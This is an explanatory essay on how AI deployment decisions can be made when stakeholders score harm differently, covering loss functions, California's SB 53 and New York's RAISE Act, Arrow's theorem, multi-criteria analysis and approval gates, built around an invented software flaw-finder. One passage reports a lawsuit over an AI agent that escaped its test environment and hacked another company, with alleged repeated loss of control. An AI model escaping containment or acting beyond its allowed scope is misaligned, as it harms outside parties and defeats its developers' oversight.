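# Making AI deployment decisions when stakeholders cannot agree on what counts as harm

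## The decision and the rival measures of harm

A deployment decision is a choice to release an AI system, release it with limits, hold it back or withdraw it. The company that built the system usually decides, within the law, but the decision affects many other people, usually called stakeholders: customers, competitors, public safety officials, and people who never use the system but whose medical records or water supply depend on someone who does. More information can help when stakeholders disagree about what will happen after a release. Often, though, they expect much the same consequences and disagree about how bad those consequences are, so no decision looks right to all of them however long they study the matter. Officials and citizens faced such deadlocks in environmental and security policy long before anyone faced them in AI, and most of the procedures for reaching a decision despite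 them (votes, approval gates, bargaining, citizens' panels, trial periods) have their longest record there.

A loss function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how bad it is, according to one party. Hardly anyone outside statistics and economics writes one out in full, but anyone who calls one outcome a nuisance and another a disaster has partly specified one. Writing the parties' views as numbers makes it easier to see where they disagree.

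### Three parties, three options

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has an AI model that finds flaws in software. A program's owner can use the model to find and repair a flaw before a criminal finds it, but a criminal can also use the model to find the flaw first. The developer can withhold the model, release it to vetted customers (software and security firms whose identity and purposes it has checked) or release it to everyone. A security regulator and a group of clinics and town councils also have a stake in the decision. The clinics and councils have weak defences, run old software and have nobody on staff to fix it. Each party scores each option from 0 (no loss) to 100 (the worst loss it can imagine).

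| Party | Withhold | Release to vetted customers | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| Security regulator | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Clinics and town councils | 10 | 45 | 95 |

Suppose all three parties agree on this forecast. If the developer withholds the model, most flaws stay hidden, and a few gangs and hostile governments go on finding some by hand. If it releases the model only to vetted customers, they repair many flaws, but each published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and organisations that install repairs late suffer break-ins for some months. If it releases the model to everyone, even more flaws are repaired, but there are far more break-ins, most of them at organisations without security staff.

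The developer scores withholding at 90 because it would earn nothing from its work. The regulator is responsible for the whole country. It worries about hidden flaws but more about mass break-ins, and vetted release achieves most of the repairs with modest harm. Clinics and councils gain little from the repairs because they install them late, and the break-ins expose their own patients and residents. Each option is therefore best for exactly one party, even though no party is mistaken about the facts.

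De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, hold that some value conflicts are fundamental, meaning that no common standard exists for ranking the competing principles. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a related idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options can be "on a par": they matter about equally but differ in kind, and neither is better. A clinic director weighing patients' privacy against a working appointment system may therefore have no number to give. That is a good reason not to read the table as a measurement, or to assume that the regulator's 40 is as large a loss as the developer's 40. It is a weaker reason to refuse to use numbers at all, because a deployment decision forces the parties to say yes or no, and the scores record roughly what they would answer.

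### Where loss functions differ

Two people can both promise to avoid harm and have different outcomes in mind. De Fine Licht and Folland report that most moral philosophers take harming someone to mean making that person's well-being worse. But some identify well-being with pleasant feeling, some with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods such as autonomy and decent living conditions. An AI system that speeds up a public service may leave citizens more satisfied but less autonomous, and whether that harms them depends on the theory of well-being. John P. Nelson describes a similar problem with fairness in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Hardly anyone opposes fairness as a general ideal, but there are bitter arguments over which particular arrangements are fair, as in the long dispute over affirmative action in hiring.

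Parties who count the same outcomes as harms may still score them differently. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, describe a debate between two schools of AI regulation. Advocates of risk-based rules, the approach the European Union's AI Act follows, treat harm as a quantity to be weighed against benefits. Advocates of rights-based rules, who point to the EU's data protection regulation, hold that everyone is owed a fixed minimum of protection, which a company either provides or fails to provide. Expressed as a loss function, the risk-based view has losses rise gradually, while the rights-based view has them jump when protection falls below the minimum. If a release exposes ten patients' records, a risk-based clinic might score the loss at 1 and a rights-based clinic at 100. Mulligan and Bamberger caution against the excesses of both approaches.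 Risk assessment does not settle which values are at risk. Rights can conflict, and a party that sees a right violated under every option will score them all at 100, so its scores will not help it choose.

Deciding whose losses to count matters as much as choosing the scale for measuring them. What benefits one group often harms another, as Nelson says of managers and workers or of competing firms. A developer can care sincerely about harm to its customers yet ignore harm to a town council that has never heard of the developer.

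The parties may also disagree about the baseline, the state of affairs against which they measure harm. De Fine Licht and Folland distinguish two accounts. On the counterfactual account, an event harms people if they would have been better off had it not occurred. On the causal account, an event harms people if it directly reduces their well-being, whatever might have happened instead. Suppose a rival has already released a similar flaw-finder. The developer will reason counterfactually that the break-ins would happen anyway, so its own release adds little harm. A clinic whose attacker used the developer's model will reason causally. De Fine Licht and Folland partly support the developer, since they accept that a harm weighs less when it would have happened regardless. For example, they give less weight to extra surveillance from predictive policing if existing methods would have produced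 it too.

Last, a party may think a wrongful release is worse than a wrongful refusal, or the reverse. Let p be the probability that the model does serious harm if released, R the loss from releasing a harmful model, and W the loss from withholding a harmless and useful one. The expected loss is p × R for release and (1 − p) × W for withholding, so release is the better choice when p is below W / (R + W). A party that thinks the two errors are equally bad will release when the probability of harm is below 50%. The threshold falls to 20% for a party that thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad, and to 10% for one that thinks it is nine times as bad. Two regulators who agree that the probability is 15% can therefore reach opposite decisions without either being inconsistent.

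Many philosophers accept what de Fine Licht and Folland call the harm–benefit asymmetry: when a harm and a benefit are equal in size, the reason against causing the harm is stronger than the reason for providing the benefit. The asymmetry favours caution only if withholding a useful model merely fails to benefit people, which again depends on the baseline. On the causal account, withholding the model makes nobody worse off. But on the counterfactual account, withholding it seems to harm a hospital that suffers a break-in through a flaw the model would have found, because the hospital is worse off than it would have been with the model.

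### What the frontier AI laws count as harm

Legislators in three American states have had to choose a measure of harm for the most powerful AI models, and their choice gives a real case of every difference just described. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, with an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its subject is the frontier model, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The Act's central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or release of such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than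 $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

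The current version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds and the same three routes. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical".

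As a loss function, the definition is a step function. Fifty serious injuries fall below the threshold, fifty-one reach it, and a death counts the same as a serious injury. The exclusions determine whose losses count and the baseline for measuring them. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property. Harm from the lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, as is harm from information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model of the kind these companies build). This last exclusion sets an unusual counterfactual baseline, a world with no foundation models, so a developer cannot rely on it by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

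Under this measure, the clinics' 95 for the invented flaw-finder falls almost to zero. Twenty break-ins at twenty clinics over a year are twenty incidents, and probably none of them reaches a billion dollars in damage or fifty-one casualties. If a criminal directs the model at each step, the attack also has a kind of human oversight, so it seems to fall outside the second route. The clinics could therefore suffer exactly the loss they feared without there ever having been a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The legislators had a reason to set the threshold high, since SB 53 covers extreme events and leaves others to other laws. But a developer who reported "no catastrophic risk" would be telling the clinics nothing about the harm they care about.

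The New York legislature first passed a version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), that used a different term, "critical harm", and measured it with different numbers. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendment replaced much of the text with language similar to California's.

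| | SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | First RAISE text, since replaced |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50, in a single incident | 100 or more, with no single-incident condition |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| Harm through a human who misuses the model | Only if the model "materially contributed", by one of the three routes | Only if the developer's part was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and precautions could have prevented or reduced it |
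| Duty at release | Publish a report | Do not release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $10 million |

California's figures also changed before the bill was final. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, lists what the bill's backers gave up to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Labour and AI safety groups supported the bill, as did Anthropic, a frontier developer. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed it. One change made the bill stricter. An earlier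 analysis by the same committee describes a version with a threshold of more than 100 people, twice the final figure. The legal measure of harm is therefore the product of a dispute among parties with different loss functions, and it is a mistake to treat it as a neutral standard that could settle the next dispute.

### Disagreement about values and about facts

In a value disagreement, the parties expect the same outcome but score it differently, while in a factual disagreement they expect different outcomes. An option's expected loss is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its loss. This separates the two kinds of disagreement, because evidence can inform the probabilities, but each party assigns the losses according to its own values.

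Suppose the only outcome in question is a wave of break-ins at clinics. Two officials both score its harm at 100, but one gives it a 10% chance after a full release and the other 60%, so their expected losses are 10 and 60. If both trust a well-run trial that puts the chance at 30%, their expected losses should both move to about 30, which resolves the disagreement. Now suppose they agree on 30% from the start, but one scores the harm at 20 and the other at 100. Their expected losses are 6 and 30. A better trial then finds that the true chance is 40%, and their expected losses become 8 and 40. The gap between them grows from 24 to 32, even though both accept the result.

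Dobbe and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the people who design AI systems. Under normative uncertainty, a norm exists and a system could learn it, for example from data about human preferences. Under normative indeterminacy, there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. They argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot remove indeterminacy and that deliberation has to. The worked table supports their argument. A survey of the three parties could establish beyond doubt that the clinics score full release at 95 and the developer at 5, but it would not show whose score ought to govern.

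Real disputes mix disagreements about forecasts with disagreements about values, partly because saying that a risk is small sounds more respectable than saying that someone else will bear it. One practical check is to ask each side whether it would change its answer if the other side's forecast proved right. If a clinic would still refuse deployment, its disagreement is about values, and another study would only delay resolving it.

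California's lawsuit against OpenAI involves disagreement about both facts and acceptable risk. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Both sides accept that this happened. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general calls the company's conduct a public nuisance that endangers critical infrastructure, and wants a court to change its practices and take the profits. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and then withheld details, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley,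 2026). Full records could settle what happened in those cases, but not how much risk a company may impose on outsiders during testing.

The case also shows a limit of the word "deployment", because a system can harm people outside a company before anyone decides to release it. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, not counting access for evaluation. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was being tested.

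### Gridlock and the default outcome

The default outcome is what happens if the parties reach no decision. It is no release where the law requires prior approval, and full release where a developer needs no permission. Gridlock occurs when no option gets the approvals it needs, so the default outcome stands even though many parties want a change.

Suppose that any change from the default needs the consent of all three parties in the worked table, and that each consents only to a change that lowers its own loss. If the default is prior approval, the model starts out withheld. Vetted release would cut the developer's loss from 90 to 40 and the regulator's from 40 to 20, but the clinics would refuse it because their loss would rise from 10 to 45. The regulator and the clinics would both refuse full release, so the model stays withheld. If the default is that no permission is needed, everyone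 starts out with the model. Vetted release would cut the regulator's loss from 70 to 20 and the clinics' from 95 to 45, but the developer would refuse it because its loss would rise from 5 to 40. It would refuse withdrawal for the same reason. The losses attached to each option are the same under both defaults, and each time two of the three parties prefer vetted release but don't get it. The outcome depends on the rule for what happens without agreement, which nobody was arguing about. That rule also determines who needs something from whom in a negotiation.

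For frontier models in the United States the state laws leave the default at release. A developer under SB 53 must publish a transparency report before or at the moment of deployment, and a large one must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, but no official has to approve them. New York's Act adds a disclosure statement, which a large developer must have on file, and a fee. That is a filing, again without approval. Even the first RAISE text, with its ban on release at unreasonable risk, left the developer to judge the risk and the attorney general to sue afterwards. (Risk thresholds can also serve as conditions that a model must meet before release, which is a different use of them.)

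Some members of Congress want to change the default. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A power to block is not a requirement for prior approval, so unless the law also made developers wait, they could release a model whenever the government failed to act in time. The override could also replace the measure of harm that three states now share with a single federal one.

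### How to judge a procedure

If the parties have different loss functions, they cannot judge a procedure by whether it found the right answer, because they disagree about what that is. They can still apply five other tests, even if their loss functions are quite different.

One test of a procedure is whether it ends in a decision. Gridlock fails this test even if some party likes the default, because no one chose it. Another test is how quickly the procedure ends. The default stays in force while the parties talk, so delay is never neutral. Each month of talks hurts the developer if deployment requires prior approval, and the clinics if it does not.

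One test of a decision is whether it lasts. A procedure that leads to a release in spring and a withdrawal in autumn may only have postponed the dispute. New York's first RAISE text does poorly on this test, since lawmakers passed it in June 2025 and had replaced it by the following March, though the replacement may do better. Another test is whether the losing parties accept the decision, which they can do without agreeing with it. One party may comply while still thinking the decision wrong, while another goes to court, lobbies for repeal or ignores the terms. A party's conduct is better evidence of acceptance than its statements.

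The remaining test is who bears the harm that is left over. In the worked table, vetted release leaves the clinics and councils with a loss of 45, more than either of the other parties bears. A procedure could reach that decision quickly, keep it in place for years and meet no resistance, simply because twenty small clinics cannot afford a lawyer.

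## Adding up the losses or voting on them

### Adding the losses

The most direct way to reach a decision from the worked table is to add up the three losses for each option and choose the option with the smallest total. The totals are 140 for withholding the flaw-finder, 105 for releasing it to vetted customers and 170 for releasing it to everyone, so this method selects vetted release. It always yields a ranking, and it accounts for how strongly each party objects to an option as well as which option that party prefers.

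The weakness of adding up losses is that the total depends on the unit each party uses. The clinics and councils might decide that they scored their losses too low and multiply their whole row by 3, or the developer might multiply its row by 4.

| Total loss | Withhold | Release to vetted customers | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 140 | **105** | 170 |
| Clinics' and councils' row × 3 | **160** | 195 | 360 |
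| Developer's row × 4 | 410 | 225 | **185** |

Any multiplier above 2 for the clinics makes withholding win, and any multiplier above about 2.9 for the developer makes full release win.

Nobody could tell from the clinics' choices alone whether the original scores were honest and the new ones exaggerated. On the original scores, vetted release is about as bad as a gamble with a 41% chance of full release and a 59% chance of withholding, because 0.41 × 95 + 0.59 × 10 is about 45. On the tripled scores, the gamble comes to about 135, which is also the tripled score for vetted release. The clinics would make the same choice between any two options or gambles on either scale. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, states the general rule that a rational person's choices determine their utilities (losses with the sign reversed) only up to multiplication by a positive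 number and the addition of a constant. Multiplying one party's losses can change which option has the lowest total, but adding a constant to them cannot, which is why adding up each party's regret (its loss minus the loss from its own best option) ranks the options just as adding up the losses does.

The scale from 0 to 100 still depends on a judgement about how losses compare, because it puts every party's worst imaginable loss at 100 and so counts those losses equally. The developer's worst loss may be bankruptcy and a clinic's may be the death of a patient during a break-in, and the parties are likely to disagree about whether these should count equally. Once they know that someone will add up the scores, each also has a reason to inflate its own.

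### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting needs no common scale, because it uses only each party's ranking of the options. If the three parties vote on the options in pairs, vetted release wins again. It beats withholding with the votes of the developer and the regulator, and it beats full release with the votes of the regulator and the clinics.

Now suppose the clinics swap their last two scores, so that vetted release costs them 95 and full release 45. They fear that vetted release leaves them with the danger and none of the defence, because they cannot get the tool that would find flaws in their own old software. The votes then go as follows:

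- Vetted release beats withholding (developer and regulator).
- Withholding beats full release (regulator and clinics).
- Full release beats vetted release (developer and clinics).

Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. If the group first chooses between vetted release and withholding, vetted release wins and then loses to full release. If it first chooses between withholding and full release, withholding wins and then loses to vetted release. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings and sets the order of votes can pick the result. Adding up the swapped scores gives no cycle. The totals are 140, 155 and 120, and full release wins, but these totals still depend on the arbitrary scales.

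The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he considered only procedures that start from rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern statement. Take a finite group of people, a fixed set of more than two options, and any procedure that turns the people's rankings (ties allowed) into a group preference. No such procedure meets all five of these conditions:

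- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. With three people and three options there are 2,197 combinations.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it strictly higher.
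- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone places a third.

Majority voting fails on social ordering, as the clinics' swap shows. The theorem applies to procedures that must handle every possible set of rankings using only those rankings, and a group deciding about one AI model may be able to relax either requirement. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, therefore go too far when they conclude from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

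### Ways around the theorem

Some sets of preferences never produce a cycle. Duncan Black, another economist, showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of voters always gives a ranking if their preferences are single-peaked. This means that one can place the options along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The original worked table has this shape. On a line from closed to open, the clinics' favourite is at one end, the developer's is at the other and the regulator's is in the middle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, here the regulator. After the swap, the clinics prefer both ends to the middle, and Black's guarantee no longer holds. Deployment disputes are therefore prone to cycles when some party thinks the compromise worse than either extreme. That is quite possible with limited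 release, which gives a tool to some people and leaves others exposed. (Discussion may sometimes bring preferences closer to a single-peaked shape.)

Another reply to Arrow is to allow comparisons between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not remove the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared across people. If they can, adding up losses becomes legitimate, and so do other rules, such as favouring whoever is worst off.

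The parties may find it easier to agree on shared words than on a shared unit. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option in a common language and that the group rank options mainly by their median grades. Suppose the parties call a loss up to 33 "light", one from 34 to 66 "serious" and anything higher "severe". In the original table, full release gets a median grade of "severe" and the other two options get "serious", so grading rules out full release but leaves the other two tied. After the swap, every option has one "light", one "serious" and one "severe", and no rule that treats the parties alike can separate them. Grading also relies on the parties using the words in the same way. If their thresholds differ widely, a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

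Another option is to drop one of the conditions. The Borda count, which gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, violates independence. On the original table, vetted release gets 7 points, withholding 6 and full release 5. But if the clinics falsely ranked vetted release last, all three options would tie on 6. Borda reportedly answered such complaints by saying that he intended his method for honest people.

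Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking creates a different problem. Allan Gibbard showed that if group indifference need not be transitive (the group may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C), the only procedures that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some set of people can impose any strict preference they all share, and each of them can block any strict preference that opposes their own. If all three parties belong to the oligarchy, the procedure is close to the rule of unanimous consent that produced gridlock under both defaults.

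De Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, does without a complete ranking. He first eliminates any AI system that is worse than another on some dimension and no better on the rest, which doesn't require weighting the dimensions. For conflicts between fundamental values, he recommends deliberation that is public, inclusive and open to appeal. If each party is treated as a dimension, the first step eliminates nothing in the worked table, because each option is best for someone. In a procurement with a dozen competing systems, it might eliminate most of them.

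### When the parties' forecasts differ too

The worked table assumes that the parties agree on what will happen. When they don't, averaging their probabilities, adding up their losses and choosing the option with the lowest expected total can select an option when everyone prefers another. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that build the group's probabilities only from the members' probabilities, and its values only from the members' values. They proved that if such a procedure adopts every belief that all members share, and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, it must copy one member's probabilities. Mongin (1995) started from the standard axioms of rational choice and showed that an observer who combines people's preferences, follows the same axioms as they do and respects their unanimous preferences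 must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version of the unanimity requirement, no such observer is possible. Both versions assume that the people differ enough in their probabilities and values.

A hypothetical test of the flaw-finder shows where the conflict arises. Leaving the regulator aside, suppose an outside laboratory offers to run a test whose result would bind the developer and the clinics. If the model passes, the developer releases it to everyone, and if it fails, the developer withholds it. The alternative is vetted release, which carries a loss of 40 for the developer and 45 for the clinics. The developer is 90% sure that the model will pass, so it expects a loss of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 13.5 from the test. The clinics are 90% sure that it will fail, so they expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 95 = 18.5. Both prefer the test to vetted release. But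 averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance of passing, which raises the expected loss to 47.5 for the developer and 52.5 for the clinics, so vetted release looks better for both. A procedure that averages the forecasts must reject the test even though both parties want it, so it cannot also respect unanimity.

Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when people agree on an option for contradictory reasons. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old ways intact. In his view, an observer can draw reasons only from the citizens' reasons. Since these conflict, the citizens' agreement supports neither building the bridge nor rejecting it.

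Parties can agree on a procedure in the same way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* describes two groups, one for an amendment and one against it, that both support a two-thirds voting rule because each believes more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side.

Mongin distinguishes the principle he criticizes from the political principle that a people may do what it unanimously decides. A regulator could therefore let the developer and the clinics bind themselves to the laboratory's test without treating their agreement as evidence that the test is the best option. The agreement may not last, though, because one of them will find out that it was wrong about the result and will then face its worst outcome or something close to it.

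Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, narrow the unanimity condition so that the group must follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they also agree on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. This removes the impossibility, and the group's probabilities and utilities must then both be weighted combinations of its members'. The theorem does not fix the weights, so the group must still decide how much the clinics count relative to the developer.

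Averaging probabilities can also give the wrong answer when people hold private evidence. Mongin describes an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks both whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each has drawn a white ball and assumes the other drew a black one, so both answer "odd". An observer who knows how they reasoned can work out that both drew white and that the number is even, but any average of their opinions would favor "odd". Parties with private evidence, such as a developer's test results or a clinic's record of break-ins, should therefore exchange it before anyone combines their forecasts.

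A group might try to avoid this problem by using a range of forecasts instead of a single probability, and preferring one option to another only if every forecast in the range favours it. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that this works only if the members' ranges overlap. If the developer puts the chance of mass break-ins between 5% and 20% and the clinics put it between 30% and 60%, a group that respects unanimity must give one of them zero weight. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows members to find some forecasts more plausible than others. The group must then ignore someone unless there is a forecast that all members consider most plausible, and even a slight difference is enough to force this. In practice, the parties should settle as much of the factual disagreement as they can before they combine anything,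 because with a shared forecast only the problem of scales remains.

### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis adds up scores across criteria, such as safety and cost, instead of across people. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes a seven-stage version for AI. The participants define the decision and the options, choose the criteria, score each option on each criterion, and agree on weights that add up to 1. They multiply each score by its criterion's weight and add up the results for each option. Then they run a sensitivity test, varying the weights to see when the top-scoring option changes. Finally, they make a judgement, which need not follow the arithmetic, and give their reasons in writing.

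The proposal includes an invented choice between two diagnostic systems for hospitals. System A trains on extensive patient data and scores 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness. System B uses less data and scores 3, 4 and 4. If accuracy has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A's total is 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w and B's is 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w, so A scores higher only when w is above two-thirds. B wins in four of the five clinical settings, and A wins only in the emergency department, by 3.4 to 3.3.

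The tipping point of two-thirds is more useful than either total. If clinicians would give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and patient advocates 0.3, they don't need to settle the difference, because B wins on both weightings. If the clinicians' weight is 0.8, the parties know what divides them, but they still need some way to choose between 0.8 and 0.3. The proposal acknowledges that no neutral rule picks out the correct weights, and that precise totals can hide the judgement that went into them. It also excludes any option that breaches a minimum standard for a value such as dignity before adding anything up. This suits the rights-based parties described earlier, but a minimum that no option meets would leave nothing to choose from.

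The best-known public use of the method concerned nuclear waste. *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), the report of Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), recounts three decades of failure. Protests ended a drilling programme for high-level waste, sea dumping, and a search for burial sites in eastern England. Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste management body, then proposed an underground laboratory at Sellafield, but the plan was rejected in 1997 after a long public inquiry. The committee began work in November 2003. It drew up a shortlist of options, which panels of experts scored after discussing the criteria. Alongside this formal analysis, the members made what they called a holistic assessment, a more intuitive discussion combining ethics, science and the views of the public. In July 2006 they recommended burial deep underground, with safe storage in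 the meantime and sites only in communities willing to take part.

That October, the government accepted the committee's recommendation of a staged process for deep burial, according to IEMA's *Radioactive waste disposal plan* (2006). *Nuclear risk management on stage*, by analysts who worked on the scoring, calls the recommendations "remarkably well-received". The committee had ended a long policy deadlock in under three years, but it is hard to say how much the scoring contributed. The committee found that its different kinds of evidence mostly agreed, so it never had to use the weights to settle a sharp conflict. It also observed that disputes over nuclear power had been fading since the late 1990s. And it chose a method of disposal without choosing a site, although protests over particular sites had defeated several earlier plans.

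### Mapping the disagreement

Whoever chooses the criteria has considerable influence over the result. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) discusses a project that trained an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and then compared 37,710 pairs of images. The researchers used majority voting to turn these judgements into training targets. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but many comparisons came out neutral, and a neutral answer may hide disagreement about what makes a street feel safe or welcoming. Mushkani accepts that such simplification is often necessary, but objects when the people affected cannot challenge the categories and nobody keeps a record of dissent.

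Multicriteria mapping, which Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex helped to develop in the late 1990s, produces a separate ranking of the options for each point of view and does not merge them into a total. *Rethinking risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 1999) reports the first trial, which compared a genetically modified crop with other ways of farming. The food company Unilever paid for it, and the researchers worked with GeneWatch, a group that monitors genetic technology, and consulted environmental and consumer organisations. 3BL Media's *High hopes for mapping idea* describes the procedure, in which each participant scores the options in an interview of about three hours. The participants then compare their results and note where they agree and differ, and in final sessions they look for common ground on which a government or company could base a policy.

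Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, argue that official risk assessment of such crops neglected many possible effects and routinely left out social and cultural concerns. Mapping is a good remedy for that, and it can reveal options that do badly from every point of view. For the worked table, a map would show that vetted release is nobody's worst option or, after the clinics' swap, that every option is somebody's worst. But in both cases someone with the authority to decide still has to choose, and the default outcome stands until they do.

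## Approval gates and vetoes

An approval gate gives every party a veto, without asking anyone to pick a winner. Each party has an acceptance bar, the largest loss it will accept, and the developer may go ahead only if no party's loss exceeds its bar, however good the other results are. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, point out that many high-stakes AI releases already work like this. Safety reviewers, compliance staff and outside experts each check the system against their own requirements, and one failed critical check is enough to stop the release.

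An approval gate does not require the parties to measure losses on a common scale. If the clinics and town councils multiply their whole row of the worked table by 3, their bar triples too, and they approve and reject the same options as before. Rescaling changed the winner when the parties added up their losses, but it has no effect here.

### Bars on the worked table

Suppose the developer's bar is 60, the regulator's 45 and the clinics' 40. Losses above a party's bar are in bold.

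| Party | Bar | Withhold | Vetted release | Full release | Vetted in 70% of sectors, withheld in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | **90** | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| Security regulator | 45 | 40 | 20 | **70** | 26 |
| Clinics and town councils | 40 | 10 | **45** | **95** | 34.5 |

Each option fails, including withholding, which the developer cannot accept. Blocking every option still leaves some default outcome in place, and under either default at least one party's loss exceeds its limit.

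The last column shows a compromise in which the developer offers the flaw-finder to vetted customers in a share p of economic sectors, such as banking and energy, and withholds it from the rest. If each party's loss is the average of its losses under the two options, weighted by their shares, the developer's loss is 90 − 50p, which meets its bar once p reaches 0.60. The clinics' loss is 10 + 35p, which stays within their bar until p is about 0.86. The regulator accepts any share, so every bar is met when p is between 0.60 and about 0.86.

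If the clinics lower the maximum loss they will accept to 30, they accept a share of at most 0.57, and no share is acceptable to both them and the developer. Releasing the model to everyone in a few sectors would not change this. Compared with withholding, vetted release adds 0.7 points to the clinics' loss for every point it takes off the developer's, and full release adds a whole point. The developer needs its loss cut by 30 points, and any mix of the three options that achieves this raises the clinics' loss by at least 21 points, to 31, which is above their limit.

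### Finding a mix from yes and no

Stakeholders rarely list their losses, but they do answer yes or no to a proposal. Choo, Goldberg and Teh ask whether an organiser who hears only those answers can find a mix of options that everyone accepts, or prove that none exists. Their model has n stakeholders and m options, and a proposal is a lottery, which gives the options probabilities (or shares) that add up to 1. Each stakeholder has a private value for each option and a private minimum, and says yes when the lottery's average value to them reaches that minimum. In one of their examples, each of three options is rejected by at least one of three stakeholders, yet all three stakeholders accept a mix of 25%, 60% and 15%.

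The organiser can work out everything one party would accept by asking it about mixes of two options at a time. The clinics accept withholding and reject vetted release, so their answer changes exactly once as the share of vetted release rises. The organiser asks about a 50% share (yes), then 75% (yes), 87.5% (no) and 81.25% (yes), halving the gap each time. After six questions, the turning point lies between 84.4% and 85.9%. If every score and bar is a whole number from 0 to 100, the turning point is a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less, so about 14 questions identify it exactly. With three options, two turning points are enough to draw the boundary between what a party accepts and what it rejects.

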